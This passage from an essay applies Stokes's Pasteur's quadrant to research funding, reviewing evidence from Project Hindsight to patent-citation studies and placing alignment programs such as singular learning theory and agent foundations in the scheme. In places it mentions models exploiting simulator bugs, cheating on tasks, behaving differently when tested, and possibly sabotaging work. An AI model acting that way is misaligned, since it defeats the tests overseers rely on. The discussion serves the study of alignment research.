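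These cases fit poorly in Stokes's second diagram. Narayanamurti and his coauthors rightly object that it lets science and technology meet only in use-inspired basic research. Von Klitzing started from a technology and made a discovery, and he need not have had a use in mind. Rudolf Diesel used Carnot's theory to develop an engine without having to add to the theory. The diagram needs more arrows to show these direct links between science and technology.

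The case against the table itself is weaker. Someone looking back over fifty years can see which discoveries led to which inventions, but a funder has to choose projects beforehand, based only on what the researchers are trying to find out and why. She also can't learn anything from six Nobel Prizes about projects that led nowhere. She could use Stokes's questions to choose projects and, decades later, use the cycle to judge her choices.

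Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, is more sympathetic. In The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant*, he calls the table "intriguing" and thinks Pasteur's name suits it. But he argues that a project aims at either discovery or invention at any given moment, and that good researchers switch quickly between the two. He thinks the fermentation work began as an attempt to improve an industrial process and turned into science, while the vaccine work began as science and led to an invention. If he is right, managers should focus less on finding people with mixed motives and more on letting projects change goals without having to apply for new funding.

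Crawford's account of the vaccines is doubtful, because research on diseases that kill farmers' animals is hardly "purely scientific". The fermentation case is also less clear than he suggests. When Pasteur looked for the source of the lactic acid, he was trying to learn both what was wrong with Bigo's alcohol and what fermentation is, and the same observation under the microscope was relevant to both questions. Crawford may be right about what a researcher is doing on a given afternoon, but Stokes was describing how researchers choose a question that may occupy them for years.

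### A test for a project

Anyone who wants to apply the scheme needs a way to classify research without knowing researchers' private motives. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton usefully described research into "basic scientific ignorance that lies at the heart of a social problem", a phrase that Stokes borrowed and Wolfe quotes. Researchers who say only that their work may one day help to cure cancer don't meet this standard, because they haven't said what people fail to understand about cancer or why that stands in the way of a cure.

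A project belongs in Pasteur's quadrant if it meets two conditions. The researchers would choose a different question if the practical problem disappeared, and they would carry on if someone gave them a fix that worked but that nobody understood. Bohr would have gone on studying the atom whatever happened to any industry, so his work fails the first condition. Edison's fails the second, because he could have stopped once he had a lamp that lasted.

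Wolfe, who studies vision, describes a project of his own that passes the test. He noticed that airport baggage screeners spend their days looking for things that are almost never there. This led him to ask how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it, a question he says he would not have asked otherwise. If an airport had found a way to make its screeners more accurate, he would still not have known why people miss rare things. The alignment researcher with two years of funding would also pass if she kept asking why a training method worked after it was working.

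Researchers can give whatever answers they think a funder wants, so it helps to look at the research plan. If the project is use-inspired, the plan should show how the practical problem led to this question rather than a related one. If it seeks understanding, the experiments should distinguish between rival explanations, and the researchers should not consider the work finished just because the fault has gone away.

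The silkworm project passes the first part of the test, because Pasteur knew nothing about silkworms until Dumas asked him to study them. The fermentation work is harder to judge, since he might have come to it through amyl alcohol anyway. A funder would also need to repeat the test from time to time, because a researcher's aims can change. In 1856 Pasteur was trying to find out why a distiller's alcohol had gone sour, and four years later he was boiling broth to settle an argument about whether life could arise from lifeless matter.

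## Does research with both aims produce more?

Pasteur showed that one person could advance both theory and industry, but funders want to know whether projects with both aims usually produce more than projects with only one. American agencies began trying to measure the benefits of different kinds of research in the 1960s, and researchers have since counted very large numbers of inventions, papers, citations and patents. Very few of these researchers sorted projects by Stokes's two questions, so most of the evidence is about whether basic research has benefits at all.

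### Missiles and contraceptives

Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology. It set up Project Hindsight to find out what the money had bought. The project examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines and a cargo plane. Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers compared most of these systems with the ones they replaced. They listed the advances that the older system lacked, then traced each one back to the people who had the idea and first showed that it could work. They called each of these episodes an event and documented 710 of them. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimates that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

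Chalmers Sherwin, who had championed the project, and its director, Raymond Isenson, published the main results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% of all events answered an already recognized defense need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning basic research done to expand knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem.

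This was awkward for the NSF, which paid for a great deal of undirected science. An early draft called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, the authors changed this to say that recent science had contributed most "when the effort was oriented". Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore describe the episode in *Where does innovation come from?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019).

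The NSF paid for its own study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It traced five civilian innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them. Its history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895. TRACES classed about 70% of the events in the five histories as "nonmission" research, which people had done to understand something without special regard for its application. It concluded that nonmission research had provided the origins of all five innovations.

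### How far back to look

Hindsight's teams ignored everything before 1945, which gave them a window of about 20 years. Counting back only 20 years from each innovation in TRACES would have excluded 70% of the nonmission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones, according to figures from Pirtle and Moore.

Suppose the researchers had found 100 events, 70 of them nonmission. A 20-year limit would remove 49 of those 70 and leave 21. If the other 30 events followed the pattern for mission-oriented research, about 19 of them would remain. The limit alone would lower the nonmission share from 70% to just over half.

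But half is still far from 0.3%, so the window can't be the whole explanation. Hindsight also excluded whatever the old and new systems had in common, so if two generations of missile relied on the same physics, Hindsight didn't count that physics. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this, and said their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science mostly reached engineers in organized form, as established theory or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses.

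TRACES had the opposite bias. Its researchers stopped counting events when an innovation first appeared, so they missed the engineering that improved it afterwards. Two of their five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, so their origins in science are unsurprising. Each team also classified events without detailed rules. Pirtle and Moore point out that a team could have counted purposeful research as nonmission only because nobody had yet named a specific application.

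Pirtle and Moore defend Hindsight's window because events were scarcer more than about five years before a system's development. But the teams counted only advances that were missing from systems 10 to 20 years older, so they were bound to find few old ones.

Another problem with counting events is that they differ enormously in importance. The transistor was one of the few Hindsight events that came from basic science, and Pirtle and Moore note that it counted the same as any other event. Hindsight's staff hoped to calculate a return on research spending but never managed to, partly because the same advance kept turning up in several weapons. Without that calculation, the low count for undirected science doesn't show that money spent on it would have done more good elsewhere.

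The final report has a better clue about Pasteur's quadrant. Four bodies of scientific work mattered to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the people guiding it were "acutely aware of the detailed problems confronting design engineers". That is close to what Stokes had in mind, though it is the judgment of defense officials, who had no comparison group.

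### Working back from cures

The argument moved to medicine in 1976, when Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on how to judge the benefits of animal research, reports that they found about 2,500 publications that had contributed to these advances. They picked out the key articles, without which the advances would not have happened when they did. Of these, 41% had no clinical orientation at the time, and 62% reported basic research.

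People who wanted more money for basic research like Bohr's often cited the finding that 62% of the key articles were basic. But only 41% of the key articles had no clinical orientation, so at least 21% were both basic and clinically oriented, which puts them in or near Pasteur's quadrant.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study in the field of newborn intensive care. They concluded that the original, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then polled experts to choose five advances in newborn care, used publication databases to trace the research behind them, and found that only 2% to 21% of it was basic. They warned against reading too much into this result. Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from definitions, because Comroe and Dripps allowed clinical papers to count as basic. A stricter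 definition would give a much lower figure for the same papers.

All these studies start from a success and look back. Starting with the research and following it forward is a better way to find out whether it leads to useful results. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that followed 101 articles published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a randomized trial, and 19 had produced at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use.

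Researchers' promises are not proof that their work is use-inspired. The articles with an industry author were about ten times as likely as the others to lead to experiments on people. Working with someone who could use the result may have helped, but companies may also have joined projects that already looked promising.

### Patents and the papers behind them

Computers later let researchers trace links between papers and patents on a scale that Hindsight's teams could not have attempted. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles to measure how many citations separate an article from the nearest patent. An article is one step away if a patent cites it, and two steps away if no patent cites it but an article one step away does.

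They found that chains of citations linked 80% of the articles with at least one citation to a later patent, and 61% of patents to an earlier article. The chains were typically two to four steps long. That makes it hard to argue that science and invention develop separately. But a citation shows only that someone knew of the earlier work, or that a patent lawyer thought it wise to mention it. The chain doesn't show whether the invention would have failed without the article at the far end.

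Ahmadpoor and Jones's most relevant result for Stokes is that patents and the articles they cite directly had notably more influence within their own fields than work further from the boundary between science and invention. A supporter of Pasteur's quadrant would expect this, since a researcher who asks a fundamental question about a practical problem should interest both scientists and inventors. But inventors are also more likely to have heard of a famous article, so its fame could have led to the patent citation. The study also measured where the work ended up, not why somebody started it, which is the basis of Stokes's table.

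In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat followed grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, made over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced articles that patents later cited. Counting only the patents that came directly from grants would therefore miss most of the agency's influence on invention.

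The study found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied an NIH grant was and whether a patent later cited its results. This weakens the argument for cutting basic research because it is useless, and equally the argument that basic research is the special source of useful things. The finding is less informative about research with both aims, because nearly everything the NIH funds has some connection to health, and even its basic grants may be closer to Pasteur's work than to Bohr's. The study therefore can't compare medical research with research that has no use in view.

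*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018), by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, came closer to testing research with both aims. It examined nearly 4,000 awards from 2009 to 2015. The department is a natural place for the comparison because it divides most of its research between basic and applied offices, but its agency ARPA-E, modeled on DARPA, funds work across the boundary.

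ARPA-E's awards had at least five times the odds of producing both a publication and a patent, compared with similar awards from the rest of the Department of Energy. Five times the odds is slightly less than five times the chance, so if 2% of ordinary awards produced both, for example, about 9% of ARPA-E's would. The agency's emphasis on invention did not seem to reduce how much science its researchers published.

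This is some of the best evidence that one project can serve both aims without sacrificing either. But ARPA-E's staff choose projects that might lead to new technology and encourage researchers to take it to market, so it is unsurprising that those researchers file more patents. The awards were also recent, and an early patent does not show that the research will make energy cheaper.

### Sixty-two million papers

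The largest of these studies is *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, by Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025). They used the language model GPT-4o to rate about 45,000 abstracts on a scale from 0 (completely basic) to 1 (completely applied). They trained a simpler statistical model to predict those ratings from the text, then used it to score 62 million papers published between 1970 and 2023.

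Among papers that won Nobel Prizes, the 1982 report by Tsui, Störmer and Arthur Gossard on their experiment with layered semiconductors scored lowest. The PCR method for copying DNA scored 0.64, toward the applied end. These scores look sensible, but the correlation between the language models' scores and human experts' ratings was only about 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores based on different models and instructions correlated much more closely with one another, at 0.92 or more, but different models can easily make the same mistake.

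Kaku and colleagues compared the scores with patent records and found that, in medicine, the more basic a paper was, the more likely a patent was to cite it. In most other fields, apart from the social sciences, patents were most likely to cite moderately basic papers.

The scale can't show that Pasteur's quadrant is at the top of that curve. The instructions to GPT-4o described basic research as driven by curiosity and applied research as driven by practical problems, and defined 0.5 as equal elements of both. The middle of this scale is therefore as ambiguous as Wolfe found the middle of the old basic-applied line. Pasteur's study of fermentation might get the same score as a routine paper with a little theory and a vague remark about applications.

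In the other half of the study, Kaku and colleagues ranked the 2.5 million scientists with at least ten papers by the average score of their first ten, and called the most basic fifth "basic scientists". They then matched papers that had a basic scientist as an author with papers that had none, so that the two groups were alike in field, year, topic, team size, seniority, past citations and range of expertise.

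Papers with a basic scientist were 38% more likely than matched papers without one to be among the most cited 1% in their field. If a paper without one had a 1% chance, its match would have about a 1.4% chance. The advantage was roughly twice as large in applied research. Basic scientists were especially likely to have conceived the research and written the paper, and their teams drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work. In business, economics and the social sciences, however, having a basic scientist on the team was associated with fewer citations.

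The matched comparison found no substantial benefit from adding an applied scientist, which is the asymmetry in the study's title. But a separate regression on about 298,000 papers found a small positive effect for applied scientists, slightly less than half that for basic scientists.

Matching can't account for differences that nobody measured. Kaku and colleagues found that basic scientists are concentrated at famous universities such as Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, but they did not match papers by university. Some of the 38% could therefore come from better laboratories, better students or the university's reputation. The result also concerns team members' backgrounds, and someone who began in basic research may no longer do any. Pasteur, for example, would always count as a basic scientist because of his early papers on crystals. A manager might reasonably conclude that an applied team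 should include someone with a background in basic research, but that is a different policy from funding use-inspired questions.

In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,715 NSF awards for education research into theoretical projects, practical projects, and balanced projects that had both aims. They compared researchers who had received their first award with others who would receive one later. After an award, researchers published more, but their papers often had fewer citations on average. Balanced projects had the best overall record, with more publications and less sign of a fall in citations.

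This supports Stokes only mildly. The categories came from the text of the proposals, where applicants have good reason to claim both theoretical and practical aims. The outcomes were all academic, so a project could do well on all of them without helping pupils learn more.

### Counting harm that does not happen

Alignment researchers have an even harder version of that problem. If somebody finds a training method that stops models from sending false tips to the police, the benefit is that the police don't receive those tips, and no patent needs to mention the method. A lab could also adopt the method without publishing anything, in which case the researcher would get no citations either.

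A high citation count can mislead as well. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were partly trying to solve an alignment problem published a way of training AI systems from people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. Thousands of papers cite the work, which shows that it was useful, but nobody can tell from the total how much of that use made AI safer and how much made it more capable or easier to sell.

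Researchers can measure prevention directly when they have a comparison. Doctors test a vaccine by comparing how many people fall ill with and without it, and a lab can train two copies of a model, one with a new method and one without, and count how often each misbehaves. This is better evidence than any citation, but it works only for failures that people can already provoke and recognize. A funder who relied on it would favor fixes for current models over research on how training generalizes, much as Hindsight's 20-year window favored directed research. If Hubinger is right that the hard part of alignment begins when people can no longer check what models do, the most important research would score lowest on this measure.

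Somebody could still run a small version of Project Hindsight for alignment. They could compare the safeguards that frontier labs use now with those of three years ago, and trace each new one back to the work behind it to learn which kinds of research the labs draw on. They would also need a list of projects that looked just as promising at the time but led nowhere. Of the treatments in the 101 medical articles, only one came into wide use, and studying it alone would have made every step toward it look worthwhile.

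## Which alignment research seeks understanding for a practical end?

A Project Hindsight for alignment would require sorting the research into kinds, which the original teams did without detailed rules. Stokes's two questions could serve as rules, and the table applies them to four alignment programs. Some projects belong in a different quadrant from their program as a whole.

| Program | A question its researchers ask | Seeks understanding? | Use guides it? | Quadrant |
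|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Could this model help someone break into a bank's computers? | Rarely | Yes | Edison's |
| Training from human feedback | How can developers get a model to do what users intend? | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly Edison's |
| Singular learning theory | Why does a network learn one way of solving a task and not another? | Yes | Yes, when alignment researchers use it | Pasteur's |
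| Agent foundations | What does it mean to pursue a goal in a world that one is part of? | Yes | Its researchers say so | On the border of Pasteur's and Bohr's |

### Tests and training methods

People who run capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially whether it has skills that could cause serious harm. They record particular facts about a particular model, much as Peterson recorded the markings of birds, but they do it so that a company can decide whether to release the model. If someone could guarantee that the model was harmless, the evaluators would have no reason to keep testing it, so their work is pure applied research. Labs still need this work, even if the results teach nobody anything general.

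In training from human feedback, which developers used for ChatGPT, a separate model learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the separate model scores highly. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), developers want surprises such as Move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a move no human would have recommended, but they don't want a program that gets a high score by exploiting a bug in its simulator. Both are unexpected ways of scoring well, and only the user's intentions distinguish them. The paper's question is therefore how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". A method that did this reliably would answer the question even if nobody knew why it worked, so most of this research belongs in Edison's quadrant. Research into why the training carries over to some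 new situations and not others is closer to Pasteur's.

### A theory of what networks learn

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment needs a theory of how training data shapes a network's internal structure. It notes that most alignment methods, including training from human feedback, work by changing that data. The resulting structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Two networks can do equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, so testing alone can't show that a widely used system is safe.

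Their candidate is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. In a neural network, many different settings of the internal numbers produce the same behavior. The theory uses a quantity called the local learning coefficient to measure how much a solution's numbers can vary. The coefficient is low when many of them can change without making the network's errors much worse, and a solution with a low coefficient is simple in this sense.

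Suppose a network could learn either a simple solution that is slightly inaccurate or a complex one that is more accurate. For an idealized learner that weighs all possible solutions by probability, the theory gives the approximate strength of the preference for the simple one after n training examples:

preference for the simple solution ≈ (difference in coefficients × log n) − (difference in average error × n)

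The learner prefers the simple solution as long as the difference in coefficients times the logarithm of the number of examples is larger than the difference in average errors times the number of examples. If the coefficients differ by 10 and the average errors by 0.01, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples. The error term grows faster, so with enough data the learner always prefers the accurate solution. The worry for alignment is that the simple solution is a shortcut that usually looks the same as the accurate solution the developers intended. With too little data, developers could get the shortcut even if the data specified exactly the right behavior.

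Real training doesn't weigh all possible solutions as the idealized learner does, and nobody has proved that it favors the same ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory to choose training data. They measured how features of a network's structure respond when one kind of example becomes slightly more common, and arranged the measurements in a table, χ. For small changes:

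change in structure = χ × change in data

Wang and Murfet could then calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce the structure they wanted. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples affected one solution's coefficient more than the other's, changed the data accordingly and trained new networks. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted as the researchers had predicted.

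This is a small version of the alignment problem, with two rules that look the same in training but differ outside it. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance, whereas someone training a large language model doesn't have a list of the shortcuts it might learn. Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used a language model with only 3 million parameters, the internal numbers set during training. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied related measurements to a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 groups of text patterns that people could interpret. The groups remained coherent in measurements from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the method of reading a model's structure may carry over to larger models more easily than the method of changing it.

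The alignment work on singular learning theory belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Researchers ask how data affects a model's structure because developers try to align models by changing data, and a fix that nobody understood would not answer their question. Much of Watanabe's mathematics would look the same if nobody had ever worried about AI, but a theory can move from Bohr's quadrant to Pasteur's when different people take it up.

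### Deconfusion

Agent foundations is the study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for any reasoning system, whether or not it is a neural network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made this its main focus from 2013. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. But an AI system in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and may have to reason about changing itself.

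In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) said the purpose of MIRI's work on these puzzles was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not expect the answers to tell engineers how to build a safe system. Soares gave infinity as an example. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty, he had learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out. He also pointed to Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought alignment was still at Faraday's stage, and that even words like "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague for the precision that a powerful AI system would require.

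MIRI's best-known result of this kind is logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being a seven, but standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from the axioms. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction and aren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities, even in principle.

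MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* defends this approach through a fictional dialogue set in a world with airplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, wants to know how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but replies that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also works on adding up ever larger numbers of ever smaller arrows, because she keeps needing to work out a rocket's position from its acceleration. When Alfonso asks how pilots will use this, she tells him he is trying to draw "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to rocket designs.

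The dialogue explains well why useful research can look irrelevant. But it has the same weakness as Flexner's story about radio when used as evidence that MIRI chose the right puzzles. Readers know that Beth is on her way to inventing calculus and orbital mechanics, but nobody knows whether logical induction is a step toward anything comparable. Beth admits this uncertainty when she adds "Or maybe not!" after saying that solving the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental.

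MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) recommends that researchers follow their curiosity "at times", even though curiosity is not the ultimate reason for the work. It argues that a researcher who constantly asks whether her work will prevent a disaster is tempted to rely on shaky assumptions, because they let her reach something solid sooner. If she instead asks what confuses her, she is more likely to recheck those assumptions. MIRI also expected better concepts to help with many failures at once, including ones nobody had predicted, so it declined to match each puzzle with a particular way AI might fail.

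Agent foundations research is difficult to place. MIRI's motive was practical, and by that standard the research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. But a research plan should show how the practical problem led to one question rather than a related one, and MIRI gave reasons for not tracing its questions back to the problem in this way. A funder would therefore have to take the connection to safety largely on trust. Soares also mentioned that most of his colleagues liked understanding the foundations of the universe, so some of them might well have studied similar puzzles anyway.

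MIRI later lost much of its hope in technical research. In 2017 it had started a more engineering-heavy push, also aimed at deconfusion. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Soares as writing in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". The update put policy and communications ahead of research, and by the end of 2024 MIRI was calling for governments to suspend frontier AI research. One commenter on the update objected that only ten or twenty people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, and that conceptual breakthroughs often look hopeless until they happen. The commenter is right that little can be concluded from the failure, but this is a poor reason for confidence, since research that will never succeed also looks hopeless beforehand.

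### Questions from a safety case

In 2024 a group of AI safety researchers proposed a way to give theorists practical questions without telling them how to answer them. They borrowed Stokes's term "use-inspired basic research" and suggested safety cases as the practical goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The researchers thought nobody could yet make one for a sufficiently advanced AI system because the necessary science did not exist.

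They compared this with nuclear power. American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that, in theory, its core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, then follow each one through the safety systems that might stop it. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump fails to start one time in 200, this route would lead to core damage about once in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies for all the routes, estimate how uncertain the total is, and compare it with the limit. They can do this because they have records of how often pumps fail and know from physics what happens to a core without cooling.

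Suppose a developer has given a model 10,000 tasks and it hasn't sabotaged any of them. If those tasks were a random sample of the ones it will face in use, the developer could be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about 3 in 10,000. But they aren't a random sample, and the model may be able to tell a test from real work. The safety case therefore needs a premise about how behavior in tests relates to behavior elsewhere, and nobody can support one. To help supply it, a theorist could ask when two networks that behave alike on one set of tasks will differ on another. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask a similar question, but she would be asking it to complete a particular safety case.

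The proposal also draws on the historian of physics Peter Galison, who used the term "trading zone" for a place where scientific cultures work together without sharing the same aims or methods. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on microwave equipment. The physicists saw the work as an application of electromagnetic theory, while the engineers saw it as a problem of getting the right output from a given input, but they developed enough common language to collaborate. The engineers gained new tools for designing circuits, and the physicists took some of the engineers' way of thinking back to particle physics.

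The 2024 group hoped that safety cases could serve the same role as the microwave equipment. Applied researchers would assemble the evidence, theorists would work on the gaps, and policymakers would decide what standard a case had to meet. The group thought applied researchers could readily see the relevance of much interpretability work, but that agent foundations would need translators.

Galison was describing collaborations that had already happened, while the group used the idea as a plan, which they acknowledged was unorthodox. The wartime researchers could also all see when a transmitter didn't work, but nobody can test a safety case for a superhuman system that way, so theorists and engineers could agree on an argument that is wrong. Still, the proposal is better than a general hope that theory will be useful, because it calls for theorists to say which step of an argument they are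 trying to support.

### Judging the research without the motive

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, also uses two dimensions to define alignment research: whether the work concerns a model's average behavior or its worst behavior, which may be very rare, and how scientific the work is. Neither dimension is the researcher's purpose. The least scientific work is engineering, which tries to make things work. Next comes the study of how models behave, and then the study of the cognition that produces the behavior. Ngo compares most machine learning researchers to the behaviorist psychologists of the 1950s, who studied what animals did and distrusted talk of what went on in their minds.

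Ngo counts work as alignment research to the extent that it is about cognition and the worst case. He classes training from human feedback as engineering that addresses something between the average and the worst case, and he considers agent foundations among the clearest examples of alignment research. His scientific dimension is similar to Stokes's question about understanding. Ngo and Stokes differ more on use, because Stokes counts any practical use, whether making chatbots more popular or preventing a catastrophe, while Ngo's worst-case dimension separates the two aims.

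Ngo leaves motives out of his scheme for two reasons. He thinks that intrinsic interest has driven most great breakthroughs, and that a field becomes factional when it admits people for having the right beliefs. He would rather see an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares about safety but finds networks dull. A critic replied that motives are easier to judge than consequences, since people usually say what they are trying to do. That works for a researcher choosing her own project, but a funder can't rely on stated motives when applicants know what it rewards. However, a theory of cognition could score well on both of Ngo's dimensions without helping anyone make a system safer. Asking Stokes's question about use would at least raise the issue.

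### The system does not exist yet

Pasteur could take samples from Bigo's vats, and Carnot could watch a steam engine, but nobody has built the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most. It is therefore doubtful that the safety of those systems can guide research the way sour alcohol guided Pasteur's.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer a related objection, that trial and error will be enough. As engineers moved to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and a deeper theory became necessary for safety. Nuclear reactors needed such theory too. These examples show that theory matters more under extreme conditions, but the steam engine is an awkward example for arguing that theory should come first, because the accidents came before the investigations.

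A better reply is that research can study something that present and future systems share. Today's models already learn shortcuts that their developers did not intend, and future models probably will too if developers keep making them by training networks on data. This reply depends on that guess about the future. In 2018 Soares expected that systems built on the principles of the time would be too opaque to align, and MIRI looked for entirely new foundations that would be easier to understand, but the frontier labs went on training neural networks. Singular learning theory is more likely to apply to future systems, but this isn't certain. Most of its results assume a fixed source of data, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from the rewards its actions receive, so it helps create its own data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has to be extended to cover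 this.

### The same understanding makes AI more capable

Research is dual-use when the same result can serve both a beneficial purpose and a harmful one. In alignment, the usual concern is that a result meant to make AI safer will also make it more capable, and so bring dangerous systems closer. For example, in 2024 OpenAI trained language models to criticize ChatGPT's answers, so that people could supervise work they found hard to check. These models found hundreds of errors in training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. Finding such errors helps people catch a model's mistakes, but correcting them also gives the developer better data for training a stronger model.

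In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results by default, because its alignment research might also help make AI more capable. Soares explained the decision with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest error a calculation could contain. It makes computing safer but not faster, and Soares thought MIRI should share alignment theory widely if it turned out like that. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Soares didn't know which of the two MIRI's work would resemble, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they could wait until they had an idea to decide whether it was safe to publish. He expected the policy to make it considerably harder to hire, raise money and get outside criticism. Secrecy also left other people with less to learn from when the research push failed.

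Dual use doesn't take a project out of Pasteur's quadrant, because Stokes asked whether a use guides the research, not whether the research has only one use. But research in the quadrant can still have bad effects. In their language model experiment, Wang and Murfet gave more weight to some examples, which made the network develop a mechanism for continuing patterns it had already seen in a text sooner than it otherwise would have. Someone who wanted a more capable model might want to do the same. A funder therefore has to ask who could use the result first and for what, which Stokes's table omits.

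### Any theory can claim a use

If a distant and indirect use is enough, almost any theorist can claim to work in Pasteur's quadrant. A mathematician could say her work might one day help someone understand neural networks, and nobody could prove her wrong.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that the problem exists even in research on networks themselves. One of its cases is "grokking", in which a network answers all its training examples correctly but gets new ones right only much later. Researchers have mostly seen it in small artificial tasks, and attempts to find it under realistic conditions have failed. Another is the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, that a large untrained network contains a small one that could learn the task just as well alone. Finding the small network usually requires training the large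 one first, which defeats the purpose of training only the small one. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these two phenomena and a third one had received more than 7,000 citations in total.

Jeffares and van der Schaar do not conclude that the work was useless. The lottery ticket idea, for example, influenced practical methods for shrinking networks so that they need less compute. They argue that the later benefits of research are hard to estimate but "not entirely random", and that researchers should prefer explanations that apply beyond the odd case that prompted them.

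That advice would rule out many narrow explanations, but it wouldn't settle the matter for agent foundations, which is very broad. Soares conceded in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress had to rest mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A claim of usefulness deserves more weight when something could show it to be false. Wang and Murfet predicted that changing certain examples would change which bracket rule networks learned, a prediction that would have failed if the networks had kept learning the same rule. A theorist whose work is further from experiment can at least name the step in a safety case that her result would support, and say what finding would make her give up on it.

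## Should interpretability aim at useful tasks or at full understanding?

Interpretability researchers have argued publicly about how soon their work should have to prove useful. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which breaks networks into working parts, hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up this goal and would work directly on problems that matter for safety.

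Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for shifting from full understanding toward useful tasks. Reverse-engineering had made less progress than the team had hoped, both in its own work and elsewhere. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things safety researchers had previously only worried about, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently in tests. The team did not want everyone to abandon the older goal. It thought most people in the field already favored curiosity-driven research, so one more researcher would probably do more good with the new approach.

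### A goal, a proxy task and two weeks

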